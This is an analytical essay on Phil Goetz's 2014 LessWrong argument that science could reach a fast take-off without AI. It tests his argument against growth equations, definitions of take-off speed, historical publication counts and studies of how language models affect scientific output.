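# Self-reinforcing growth of scientific knowledge and the possibility of a fast take-off without AI

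## The claim that science could take off without AI

Growth of knowledge is self-reinforcing when what people already know helps them find out more, so that discovery speeds up as knowledge accumulates. The most familiar version of this idea is about machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from Good's passage and works out the mathematics. In October 2014 Phil Goetz, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, made a similar claim about human science. He wrote that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the knowledge already held, the result would be a fast take-off without AI. A fast take-off is a change from ordinary to vastly greater capability within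 days or months, too quick for society to respond step by step.

Goetz was taking part in a LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, organised the group. Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, announced it, and the weekly discussions began on 15 September, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014). By 13 October the group had reached Bostrom's third chapter, the subject of the post *Superintelligence 5* (2014). There Bostrom describes how a mind could surpass ours by thinking faster, by thinking better, or by consisting of a great many lesser minds working together. He calls the last of these collective superintelligence, and Goetz objected to this part of the discussion.

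### MegaEarth

Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our present technology for communication and coordination but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion people would include about 700,000 such geniuses, along with many more people who are only slightly less able. Bostrom expects such a planet to produce new ideas and technologies rapidly, and he considers it a loosely integrated collective superintelligence.

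His threshold for superintelligence is high enough that neither a 50% larger population nor a better format for academic conferences would bring the world close to it. But he measures from the early twenty-first century, and he notes that an earlier baseline would give a different result. World population has grown at least a thousandfold over the many thousands of years since the Pleistocene, and people have developed writing and printing in that time, so humanity today already looks close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

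Goetz argued that genius-level work does not grow with population. By his figures, Newton's Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, under a sixth of its present population, and Aristotle's Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals in the fourth century BC. He added that there may be a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers today as in the Vienna of Mozart and Beethoven, and they are better trained, but nobody can point to a thousand Mozarts. He concluded that there is about one Einstein per generation, whatever the population.

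Goetz's claim is about how much work gets recognised, and doesn't imply that talent has become rarer. When another participant pressed him on the composers, he said that there may well be ten thousand alive who are better than Mozart, but that the public cannot recognise so many. Similarly, MegaEarth might contain 700,000 people as able as Newton, but on Goetz's view its scientific community would notice and take up the work of only a few. Someone else in the thread objected that he had chosen his places because they had a Newton or an Aristotle, which makes small populations look more productive than they were. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

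Using four lists of significant advances, Goetz also reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. "The limiting factor is organizational," he wrote. He argued that more people and money produce more scientific activity, but the community's capacity to notice and spread good work does not keep up. On this view, adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, whereas solving the organisational problems "would produce results similar to a fast singularity".

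### Proportional returns and synergy

A participant asked whether that last phrase meant that research would quickly become much more effective, or something more specific. Goetz answered with two hypotheticals in consecutive sentences, which are easy to confuse but describe quite different worlds.

The difference is between a stock and a flow. A library that owns 10,000 books and buys 500 a year has a stock of 10,000 books and a flow of 500 books a year. Similarly, the stock of knowledge, k, is everything people know at a given time, measured in any chosen unit. The flow, dk/dt, is the amount they add per unit of time.

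Goetz first supposed that returns were proportional to effort, so twice the scientists and twice the money would bring twice the advances. He guessed that science would then yield "maybe 6 orders of magnitude" (a million times) more important advances each year than it does now. He did not derive the figure. The fall he reported in output per scientist accounts for three or four of the six orders. He may have based the rest on the growth in money spent per scientist, since elsewhere in the thread he divides output by money as well as by people.

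The growth in this hypothetical is not self-reinforcing. If effort stays fixed, so does the flow, however large it is, and the stock grows linearly. The library that buys 500 books every year takes 20 years to double its original 10,000, and another 40 years to double again.

He then turned to what he called "synergy", in which the flow is proportional to the stock:

dk/dt = ak

Here a is the growth constant, the fraction by which the stock grows per unit of time. A library of 10,000 books that grew by 5% a year would have 20,000 after about 14 years and 40,000 after another 14. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size, is about 14 years and never changes, which makes the growth exponential. Goetz wrote the equation with a set to 1 and no unit of time, and solved it to get an exponential, k = Ce^t. He described this case as "a fast take-off scenario, just without AI".

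Goetz called synergy "oft-theorized" without naming the theorists, but the description is fair. Ord suggests that growth in proportion to size may be the best known of all differential equations, and gives the textbook example of an animal population in which births exceed deaths at a steady rate. He also cites little-known work by computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who wrote related equations for machines that speed up their own improvement. Among economists, Michael Kremer used such equations in 1993 to connect the growth of population and technology over the last million years. The mathematics was therefore not new in 2014, but Goetz added the suggestion that ordinary science, run differently, could take off.

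### The argument in five premises

Goetz never set his reasoning out in order. Gathered from his comments, it comes to this:

1. Knowledge could grow in proportion to itself. Goetz puts this forward as a state that science might reach, and he plainly does not think that science had reached it by 2014.
2. Growth in proportion to the stock is exponential. This is a piece of calculus, and it holds for books or rabbits as much as for knowledge.
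3. Exponential growth of knowledge is a fast take-off. Goetz moves from the equation to the take-off within a sentence, and gives no value for the growth constant in any real unit of time.
4. Science falls short of such growth for organisational reasons. Scientists produce far more than their colleagues can read, and in his view the community allocates money and research topics badly.
5. People could remove those reasons. Goetz writes of "merely" recognising and solving the organisational problems, as though this were the easy part.

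If all five hold, human scientists could bring about a fast take-off by organising themselves better.

Another participant asked how much the fact that organisations have not taken off should lower anyone's expectation that AI will. Goetz replied, "That's the question," and qualified his own argument. He said that knowledge carries overhead costs and might grow only logarithmically. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1,000,000 is 6. If knowledge grew as the logarithm of resources, raising a budget from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 would only double what people know. Resources would have to grow exponentially for knowledge to grow linearly, a possibility that Goetz also mentions.

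He added that much depends on how one measures knowledge. It was still growing exponentially if counted in bits, but probably not if counted by the number of distinctions or predictions that people can make about the world. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) If bits are the right unit, science already grows exponentially, so there is no shortfall for premise 4 to explain, and premise 3 would imply that a fast take-off is already happening. If distinctions are the right unit, the shortfall may well be real, and it is unclear whether knowledge of that kind could ever grow in proportion to itself.

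All of this comes from forum comments, written quickly in reply to other people. The counts of advances come from a study that Goetz had not published, though he offered to email a draft to readers who asked for it. He had no direct count of scientists, so he inferred their numbers from the growth in scientific journals. In a follow-up comment he doubted this inference, because publications per scientist and authors per paper had both risen and he did not know whether the two cancelled out. The conjecture in the *Superintelligence 5* thread is clear enough to test, but the numbers need support from other sources.

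### What counts as fast

Premise 3 also needs a meaning for "fast", and at least three are in use.

Bostrom classifies take-offs by how much time people have to react. He measures the time from roughly human-level machine ability to "strong superintelligence", which is far beyond the combined abilities of present humanity. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the group's post for the following week, summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Governments can try a policy, see it fail and try another during a slow take-off, but during a fast one they can rely only on preparations they have already made.

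Human science doesn't start from a machine, so the test has to be adjusted to fit Goetz's case. The natural start is humanity's present collective ability, and the natural finish is something like MegaEarth. Bostrom doubted that better organisation could cover that distance quickly. He treats the growth of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He thinks organisations are highly recalcitrant, since the world puts a vast effort into running them better and gains perhaps a couple of percent a year. Because their members work at human speed, he finds it hard to see how even radical reform could give more than a slow take-off. Goetz was therefore contradicting the book's next chapter as well as the one under discussion.

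In 2009 Goetz defined a fast take-off as one that takes less than six months. This is looser than Bostrom's minutes to days, and it includes the shorter of the take-offs that Bostrom calls moderate.

Economists and forecasters usually look at output instead. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year in the world economy. He explains that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, and that at 30% it would double every two or three. A decade of ordinary progress would then take a year, and the electrification of British and American factories and homes, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still uses the 30% figure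 in an "intelligence explosion" scenario, based on a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which world growth jumps to 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028 onwards. But this threshold measures the value of goods and services, so knowledge counts only through its effect on them. Davidson allows that the economy could reach the threshold even if fundamental physics progressed no faster.

The three tests can give opposite results for the same curve. If the stock of knowledge grew by 30% a year, the economists' figure applied to knowledge itself, it would take about 26 years to grow a thousandfold, used here as a stand-in for "vastly greater". That is a slow take-off on Bostrom's scale. After Goetz's six months, the stock would be only 14% larger. To grow a thousandfold in six months, it would have to double about every 18 days.

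## What growth in proportion to knowledge implies

Goetz solved dk/dt = k by rearranging it to dk/k = dt, integrating both sides to get ln(k) = t + C, and rewriting that as k = Ce^t. Here ln is the natural logarithm, whose base e is about 2.718. In the last equation, C is the stock of knowledge at time zero.

The equation makes growth exponential, but how fast knowledge grows depends on the unit of time. The stock doubles when e^t = 2, at t = ln 2, or about 0.69 units. If the units are years, knowledge doubles every 8.3 months. If they are decades, it doubles about every seven years, and if they are days, in under 17 hours.

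Putting back the growth constant solves the problem:

dk/dt = ak, which gives k = k₀e^(at)

where k₀ is the stock at the start. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by a. The constant has a unit, "per year" or "per decade", and its inverse is a length of time. The textbook *Mathematical modelling in Physics*, in the chapter on exponential growth, writes it that way round. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) sets the constant equal to 1/τ, where τ is a characteristic time, the time the stock takes to grow by a factor of e. Goetz's version makes τ equal to one unit, whatever the unit is.

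The constant a is close to the annual percentage growth when growth is slow, but the annual percentage is well above it when growth is fast, because new knowledge immediately helps produce more. With a = 0.04 per year, the stock of knowledge grows by 4.1% in a year, and with a = 1 it grows by 172%. Growth of 30% a year, the economists' threshold applied to knowledge, corresponds to a = 0.262.

| Growth constant, per year | Growth in one year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
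|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4.1% | 17.3 years | 173 years |
| 0.1 (Goetz's equation, time in decades) | 10.5% | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 0.262 | 30% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 1 (Goetz's equation, time in years) | 172% | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| 13.8 | a millionfold | 18 days | 6 months |

Every row of the table counts as synergy in Goetz's sense, but only the last is a fast take-off by the six-month definition he gave in 2009, if "vastly greater" means a thousandfold. Even if time is measured in years, which would make growth extremely fast for science, the stock would be only 65% larger after six months. So the third premise of his argument, that exponential growth of knowledge is a fast take-off, is false as it stands. It holds if a is large, but growth can be proportional when a is small, as in a savings account that pays 1% a year.

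An exponential curve also has no point at which it takes off. With a = 0.04, knowledge grows by 4% a year at every date. A take-off is a change of pace, so it would have to come from science switching to proportional growth from something slower, or from a jump in a. Goetz had such a switch in mind, the reform of scientific organisation, but whether it would lead to a fast take-off depends on the value of a after the reform. Ord argues that a tenfold speed-up in AI research, giving a decade of progress every year, could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed. On an exponential curve, a tenfold speed-up multiplies a by ten, which would cut a doubling time of 17.3 years to about 21 months.

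### The feedback exponent

Exact proportionality is also only one possibility among many. Twice the knowledge might bring more than twice the flow of new knowledge, or less. Economists allow for this by raising the stock to a power:

dk/dt = ak^φ

The power φ is the feedback exponent. At φ = 1 the equation describes synergy. At φ = 0 existing knowledge doesn't affect the flow, as with the library that buys 500 books a year however many it already owns. At φ = 0.5 the stock has to quadruple for the flow to double. A negative φ would mean each discovery makes the next one harder.

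Dividing both sides by k gives the growth rate, ak^(φ−1). This rate is constant only if φ = 1. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as the stock rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with the stock, and each doubling takes less time.

The full solution takes one more step. For any φ other than 1, moving the k terms to one side and integrating gives

k^(1−φ) = k₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)at

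When φ is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily for ever, and the stock ends up growing as time to the power 1/(1−φ). That is time squared for φ = 0.5 and time to the thousandth power for φ = 0.999, which is extremely steep but still slower in the end than any exponential. When φ is above 1, the factor (1−φ) is negative and so is the power on the left. The right-hand side then shrinks to zero at a definite date, and as it does so k goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is

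t* = 1 / ((φ−1) a k₀^(φ−1))

Suppose the stock starts at 1 and a = 0.04, so growth begins at about 4% a year whatever the value of φ. After 50 years the stock is 4 if φ = 0.5 and 7.4 if φ = 1. If φ = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity in exactly 50 years.

| Size of the stock | Years to reach it, φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.7 | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 34.7 | 25 |
| 16 | 150 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
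| 1,000 | 1,531 | 173 | 48.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 49,950 | 345 | 49.95 |

The three columns are close for the first couple of decades. About half a year before the φ = 1.5 curve's final date, the stock is some 9,400 times its original size, and from there it grows a thousandfold in under six months. The exponential with the same constant never grows that fast. A modest starting rate is therefore compatible with a fast take-off if the exponent is above 1. Goetz's equation, with φ = 1, needs an enormous constant from the outset to produce one.

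In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), the economist Robert Solow judged an exponent of exactly 1 to be about as likely as the tooth fairy. He was criticising models in which output is exactly proportional to capital, some of which counted the stock of knowledge as capital. It was already known that slightly diminishing returns would stop such a model from producing permanent growth. Solow added that slightly increasing returns would make output infinite in a finite time. With an exponent of 1.05, adding 20% to capital raises output by a little over 21%, a departure from proportionality that might be undetectable in data. Yet if the economy invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital about equal to a year's output, its output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

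I think this rules out treating synergy as a law that science could follow forever, but it matters much less over a few decades.

 

With the same starting stock and a = 0.04, the stock after 50 years is 6.7 if the exponent φ is 0.95, 7.4 if it is 1, and 8.2 if it is 1.05. Nobody can measure knowledge precisely enough to distinguish these results. Over the next half-century, exponential growth is a fair approximation to all three, and the size of a matters more than whether φ is slightly above or below 1.

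The power law is itself an assumption. Ord points out that if the flow were proportional to k multiplied by its own logarithm, k would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. Whether k reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the total time needed to pass through every level of k, including levels nobody has reached yet. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot settle the question unless one assumes a formula for the levels outside that range.

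### Why the infinite date never arrives

Any real stock is finite, so when φ is above 1 the formula has to fail before the date when it predicts an infinite stock. In the best-known example, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates in 1960 and found that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their curve corresponds roughly to φ = 2, and on such a curve the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

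Von Foerster's formula fit world population well for a long time. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains that the population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, but only 48 years to reach four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion, in 2022. It was still only a little over eight billion on the predicted doomsday, November 13, 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) interviews the historian Alan MacEachern, who dates the formula's first serious errors to around 1993, and the biologist Joel Cohen, who says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen's criticism may be unfair, since Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the 1960 paper as tongue-in-cheek and notes that it expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep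 the population in bounds.

The curve showed no sign of the change before it happened, and the fitted date was never stable. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) repeats a calculation from the 1960 paper in which Charlemagne, using data up to 800, would have predicted that the curve would reach infinity in 300 years, and Napoleon would have predicted 30 years.

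The date at which the formula reaches infinity depends even on how "doubling time" is defined. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about AI software with an exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The formula reaches infinity in 16.7 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the current growth rate, and in 19 months if it is the time the first doubling actually takes.

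Delay also limits the growth of knowledge. In the equation, a discovery helps other research immediately, but in practice someone has to write it up, other people have to read it, and students need years to learn enough to build on it. Ord shows that if each cycle of feedback takes at least some fixed time, the stock of knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, however strong the feedback. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay before improvements come into use.

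Suppose the stock in the worked example, with φ = 1.5 and a = 0.04, grows in yearly steps, so that each year's additions depend on the stock at the start of that year. After 50 years it is about 182 instead of infinite, but it passes a million in year 58. This delay removes the infinity and postpones the take-off by a few years.

The prediction of infinite growth at a finite date is therefore a poor argument against hyperbolic models as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* lists it among the objections to models that predict explosive growth, and it does show that they are wrong about the final moment. Such a model could still describe a long stretch of the rise before some ceiling or shortage slowed it, as a hyperbola did for centuries of population growth. An exponential can likewise describe the early part of an S-shaped curve.

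### The choice of scale

There are many ways to measure what people know, and the growth law changes with the measure chosen. The discussion so far has set this aside and treated k as a number that could simply be read off.

Converting between proportional units doesn't change the pattern of growth. If every book has 300 pages, a library that doubles its books also doubles its pages. But the pattern can change when one scale is a curved function of another. Suppose that k grows exponentially, as e^(at). Its logarithm is then at, which grows linearly, so someone who measures the same discoveries by ln k finds the same amount added every year and no feedback, while someone who uses e^k finds growth faster than any exponential.

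The growth rate also depends on whether we count ideas or pairs of ideas. A thousand ideas can form about half a million pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of ideas. If ideas double every 17.3 years, pairs double every 8.7 years. Both counts grow exponentially, but the growth constant for pairs is twice that for ideas.

Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The programs' strength has therefore grown roughly exponentially, and it is not obvious which description is better. Whether invention appears to grow linearly or exponentially also depends on the measure. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1860,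 while the number of distinct technology codes used to classify them grew only linearly up to 1980.

A suitable choice of scale can make any steadily growing stock look like synergy. For example, we could define the "knowledge" of the library that adds 500 books a year as e^(N/500), where N is its number of books. That quantity multiplies by e every year, so it grows in proportion to itself, even though the library adds books at a constant rate. "Growth in proportion to knowledge" is therefore meaningful only if the scale was chosen for some reason other than making the equation hold.

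Whether growth reaches infinity by a finite date depends less on the choice of scale. If k goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord uses this to argue that the test for such growth is the same on a wide range of scales. It is not the same on every scale, since a machine's average time between failures can go to infinity while its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord's argument does not save Goetz's claim, because k does not reach infinity at any finite date in Goetz's equation.

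A test for a take-off should not depend on k. One option is to measure how long people take to solve a fixed set of problems, or new problems of equal difficulty. If work that once took ten years now takes one month, research has sped up 120-fold, whether knowledge is counted in books, pairs of ideas or logarithms. Another option is economic output, which statisticians already measure. But output also rises when more people go to work, and a discovery in pure mathematics may add nothing to it for a century.

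### What the equation leaves out

Goetz's equation has only one variable. It leaves out researchers, money and attention, even though he explains why science falls short by how the scientific community uses them.

Growth models in economics usually include the first two. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), for example, next year's stock of knowledge is the surviving part of this year's stock plus new knowledge. New knowledge depends on the existing stock, research spending and the number of scientists. A separate parameter measures how much the existing stock helps when the other inputs stay fixed. That parameter is the real counterpart of φ, and one cannot determine it from a graph of k.

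Suppose a field has 10,000 results and 400 researchers, each of whom produces one new result a year. Earlier results don't help them produce new ones, so φ = 0, but the number of researchers grows exponentially at a rate of 0.04 per year. The field adds 4% to its stock of results in the first year, and it keeps growing at that rate because the stock and the workforce grow at the same rate. Its history fits dk/dt = 0.04k perfectly, even though existing knowledge doesn't contribute to discovery.

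The difference appears when hiring stops. After 50 years the field has about 74,000 results and nearly 3,000 researchers. If the workforce stays constant from then on, so does the number of new results per year, and the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 50. Under true synergy, the total would keep doubling every 17.3 years. So a record of exponential growth is weak evidence for synergy unless somebody has held the inputs fixed or corrected for them.

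The inputs may themselves depend on knowledge. Better farming feeds more people, some of whom become researchers, and useful discoveries pay for further research. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* analyzes the case where knowledge and capital each speed up the other's growth. If capital and the number of innovators are constant, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date only if its own exponent is above 1. If capital grows along with knowledge, their exponents only need to add up to more than 1, so knowledge can reach infinity at a finite date even if it would grow more slowly than exponentially with capital held constant.

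Bellina and colleagues' model of world output has the same structure. They assume that output grows at a rate proportional to output times population. Since population has historically tracked the square root of output, the combined exponent is 1.5, as in the worked example above. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from population rising with output, so if population stopped growing, the exponent would fall to 1 and the model would no longer predict infinite output at a finite date.

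Limited attention, by contrast, would slow growth. If a scientific community can take in only so many new results a year, as Goetz believed, then the amount of new knowledge that anyone uses each year stops rising once it reaches that limit, whatever the value of φ. From then on, the stock of used knowledge grows linearly.

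## Knowledge measured in bits

Goetz thought that knowledge was still growing exponentially when measured in bits. That measurement can refer to three different quantities, which can differ by a factor of a thousand for the same file.

### Storage, surprise and the shortest program

Storage is the space a file takes up. A paper of 50,000 characters, at eight bits each, occupies 400,000 bits whatever the characters are.

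Shannon information, which the engineer Claude Shannon defined in 1948, measures how surprising an outcome is. If a reader gives an outcome probability p, it carries log₂(1/p) bits. A result the reader thought had one chance in two carries one bit, and a result with one chance in 1,024 carries ten. The amount therefore depends on what the reader expected as well as on the result.

The algorithmic information in a file is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the file and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, who later wrote equations for self-improving machines, was one of three people who independently arrived at this idea in the 1960s.

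| File | Storage, in bits | Shannon information | Algorithmic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise: a million coin tosses | 1 million | 1 million, for a reader who expects a fair coin | About 1 million |
| A thousand copies of one paper | 400 million | About 100,000, for a reader who expects copies | About 100,000 or less |
| Planetary positions for a century | 11.7 million | Almost none, for a reader who knows the law and the starting positions | Perhaps 10,000 |

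The noise scores about as high on all three measures as a file of its size can, but a reader learns only how some coins fell. It has no short description because there are too few short programs for most files to have one. Fewer than one in a million files of any given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

A program that produces the thousand copies needs the text of one copy and an instruction to repeat it. Ordinary compression software shrinks English prose to about a quarter of its size, which gives the figure of 100,000.

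The planetary table lists two coordinates for each of eight planets on every day of a century, or 584,400 numbers at 20 bits each. A program can regenerate them from the law of gravitation (with Einstein's small correction for Mercury), the masses of the sun and planets, and their positions and velocities on the first day. If the program is 10,000 bits long, which is a guess, finding the law makes the shortest known description of the table about a thousand times shorter. If an almanac prints the law beside the table, storage goes up by a page, even though the table is no longer needed. Algorithmic information hardly changes, because a short program for the table already has to contain the law.

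No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given file, so nobody can compute the algorithmic information of the scientific literature. Its Shannon information depends on whose expectations one uses. In practice, the claim that knowledge grows exponentially in bits is therefore about how much storage space the literature takes up.

### Price's law

Nobody has a yearly record of the literature's size in bits going back to the seventeenth century, but databases record how many papers were published each year. The paper count can stand in for size in bits as long as the average length of a paper doesn't change too much. Even if papers had shrunk to a tenth of their original length since 1665, the annual growth rate in bits would be only about 0.6 percentage points lower than the growth rate in papers.

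The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made such counts famous in the early 1960s. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) quotes his law that science grows at a rate proportional to its current size: "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". This law is the same as Goetz's synergy equation, dk/dt = ak, and predates it by half a century. Price found that science doubled every 10 to 15 years, which puts a between 0.046 and 0.069 per year. He expected growth to slow because people and money are limited, and eventually to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

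Bornmann and his co-authors tested both shapes. They took yearly publication counts up to 2018 from four databases (Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science) and turned them into running totals. Only Dimensions goes back to 1665, and Web of Science starts in 1900. They filled the missing years with statistical estimates, so the early part of the curve is the least certain.

Over the whole period the total grew by 4.10% a year and doubled every 17.3 years, almost exactly the a = 0.04 of the earlier worked examples. A single exponential fitted the full set of publications better than a logistic curve did, although the logistic was slightly ahead for the physical and technical sciences taken alone. Both fitted much worse than a chain of exponentials with different rates. These are the four main phases:

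| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Within each phase, the literature grew roughly in proportion to its size, but the growth rate changed from one phase to the next. It fell after 1881, during two depressions and two world wars, and by 2018 it had not returned to its level in the industrial revolution. If the feedback exponent φ were clearly above 1, the growth rate would have risen as the literature grew. Comparing only the first and last phases, between which the literature grew more than 20,000-fold, gives a φ of about 1.06, but this estimate is unreliable because it ignores the fall in between.

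The rate also depends on what one counts. In an earlier paper, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted papers in Web of Science alone and found growth of about 3% a year from 1980 to 2012. When they counted the references in those papers instead, they found growth of 8 to 9% a year since the period between the world wars, which is probably too high because scientists stop citing old papers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) cites an estimate that the world published 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, or growth of 6.6% a year.

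### Twenty-one doublings without a take-off

At 4.1% a year, the literature multiplies by 1.041³⁶¹ between 1665 and 2026. That is about two million, or 21 doublings.

A factor of two million is far more than the thousandfold rise used earlier to represent "vastly greater", and twice the factor by which MegaEarth's population exceeds ours, but the increase took three and a half centuries. Even at 5.62% a year, the fastest rate in the table, a thousandfold rise would take 126 years. If bits are the right unit, something close to synergy has held throughout those three and a half centuries, and governments have had decades to respond to each doubling or two. The historical record, like the algebra, therefore contradicts the premise that exponential growth of knowledge is a fast take-off.

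At 361 years, the whole period would be a slow take-off on Bostrom's scale, and it is far longer than Goetz's own six months. A defender of Goetz could still call it a take-off, because Newton would probably find the present world as strange as anything in Bostrom's book.

A larger growth constant does not guarantee a take-off either if the unit is storage. GenBank, the public archive of DNA sequences, doubled about every 18 months in its first 25 years, from 1982. That is nearly 60% a year, twice the economists' threshold for explosive growth. The archive grew a hundred-thousandfold as sequencing machines and disks became cheap. Biology advanced a great deal in those years, but nothing suggests that biologists' understanding grew by the same factor.

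### Repetition and headcount

Many papers are redundant, but this inflates a growth rate measured by counting papers only if the redundant share has risen. Some papers repeat earlier work outright, and others each report a piece of one result that was split into the smallest parts a journal would accept. If half of all papers had always been redundant, the other half would still have doubled every 17.3 years.

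There is some evidence that knowledge has grown linearly. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) cites a count of new phrases in paper titles that grew roughly linearly while the number of papers grew much faster. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, found a similar result using Shannon's measure of information. They built yearly citation networks from 213 million publications dated 1800 to 2020. For each network, they calculated the average surprise in learning which paper a randomly chosen citation link touches, then subtracted the uncertainty that remains once one knows how later papers descend from earlier ones. They call the difference knowledge, and found that it rose almost linearly.

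However, their method could hardly have produced a different result. The average surprise over N papers cannot exceed log₂ N, so the ceiling on their index rises by only one bit each time the number of papers doubles. If that number doubles at regular intervals, the ceiling rises linearly, and the index could not have grown exponentially for long, whatever scientists had discovered. The index also does not reflect what any paper says. The count of title phrases is better evidence, though a new phrase may not express a new idea.

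Another objection is that the literature may have grown only because there were more scientists, with no help from existing knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues think this explanation is more plausible, based on a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. The number of papers per scientist went up, but so did the number of co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly fallen.

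*Plea to publish less* (Singh 2022), an opinion piece by a physicist, puts the number of scientists at about 300,000 in 1935 and 10 million in 2016, an increase of 4.4% a year. If each scientist had kept writing papers at the same rate, this increase alone would account for most of the growth in papers since the Second World War. The literature may therefore resemble the imaginary field of 400 researchers described earlier, which grew exponentially without synergy. Goetz's third premise fails either way, since it concerns exponential growth whatever its cause.

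### Language models and the paper count

For most of the period since 1665, a larger scientific literature at least meant that people had spent more hours writing. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have weakened that connection.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers built a detector based on differences in word frequency between human-written and machine-rewritten abstracts, and counted each author as a language model user from the first abstract it flagged. From then on, these authors posted 36% more preprints than similar non-users on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

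Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how adoption is dated. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one, so "adoption" tends to fall in a busy month. The month before has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. Output then appears to rise even if nothing has changed. The apparent rise was just as large when they replaced the detector with a search for the word "data", "paper" or "find".

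*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, the reply by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), identified adopters by the papers they wrote in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. But this test has no control group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would inflate the estimate. A more cautious design gave about 7%. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues still don't claim that language models caused the increase. Some increase looks likely, but the original 36% is probably too high for arXiv.

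Their finding about quality does not depend on the disputed dates. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if the detector found no sign of a language model, but less likely if it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex prose had been weak evidence of careful research, but in papers with signs of a language model it was evidence of less careful research.

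Public health has an example close to the thousand copies of one paper. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites two studies of papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can use. Papers that look for a statistical link between a single factor and a health outcome had appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, but their number jumped about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Hundreds tested the same factor and outcome as another paper, and this redundancy rose seventeenfold between 2022 and 2024.

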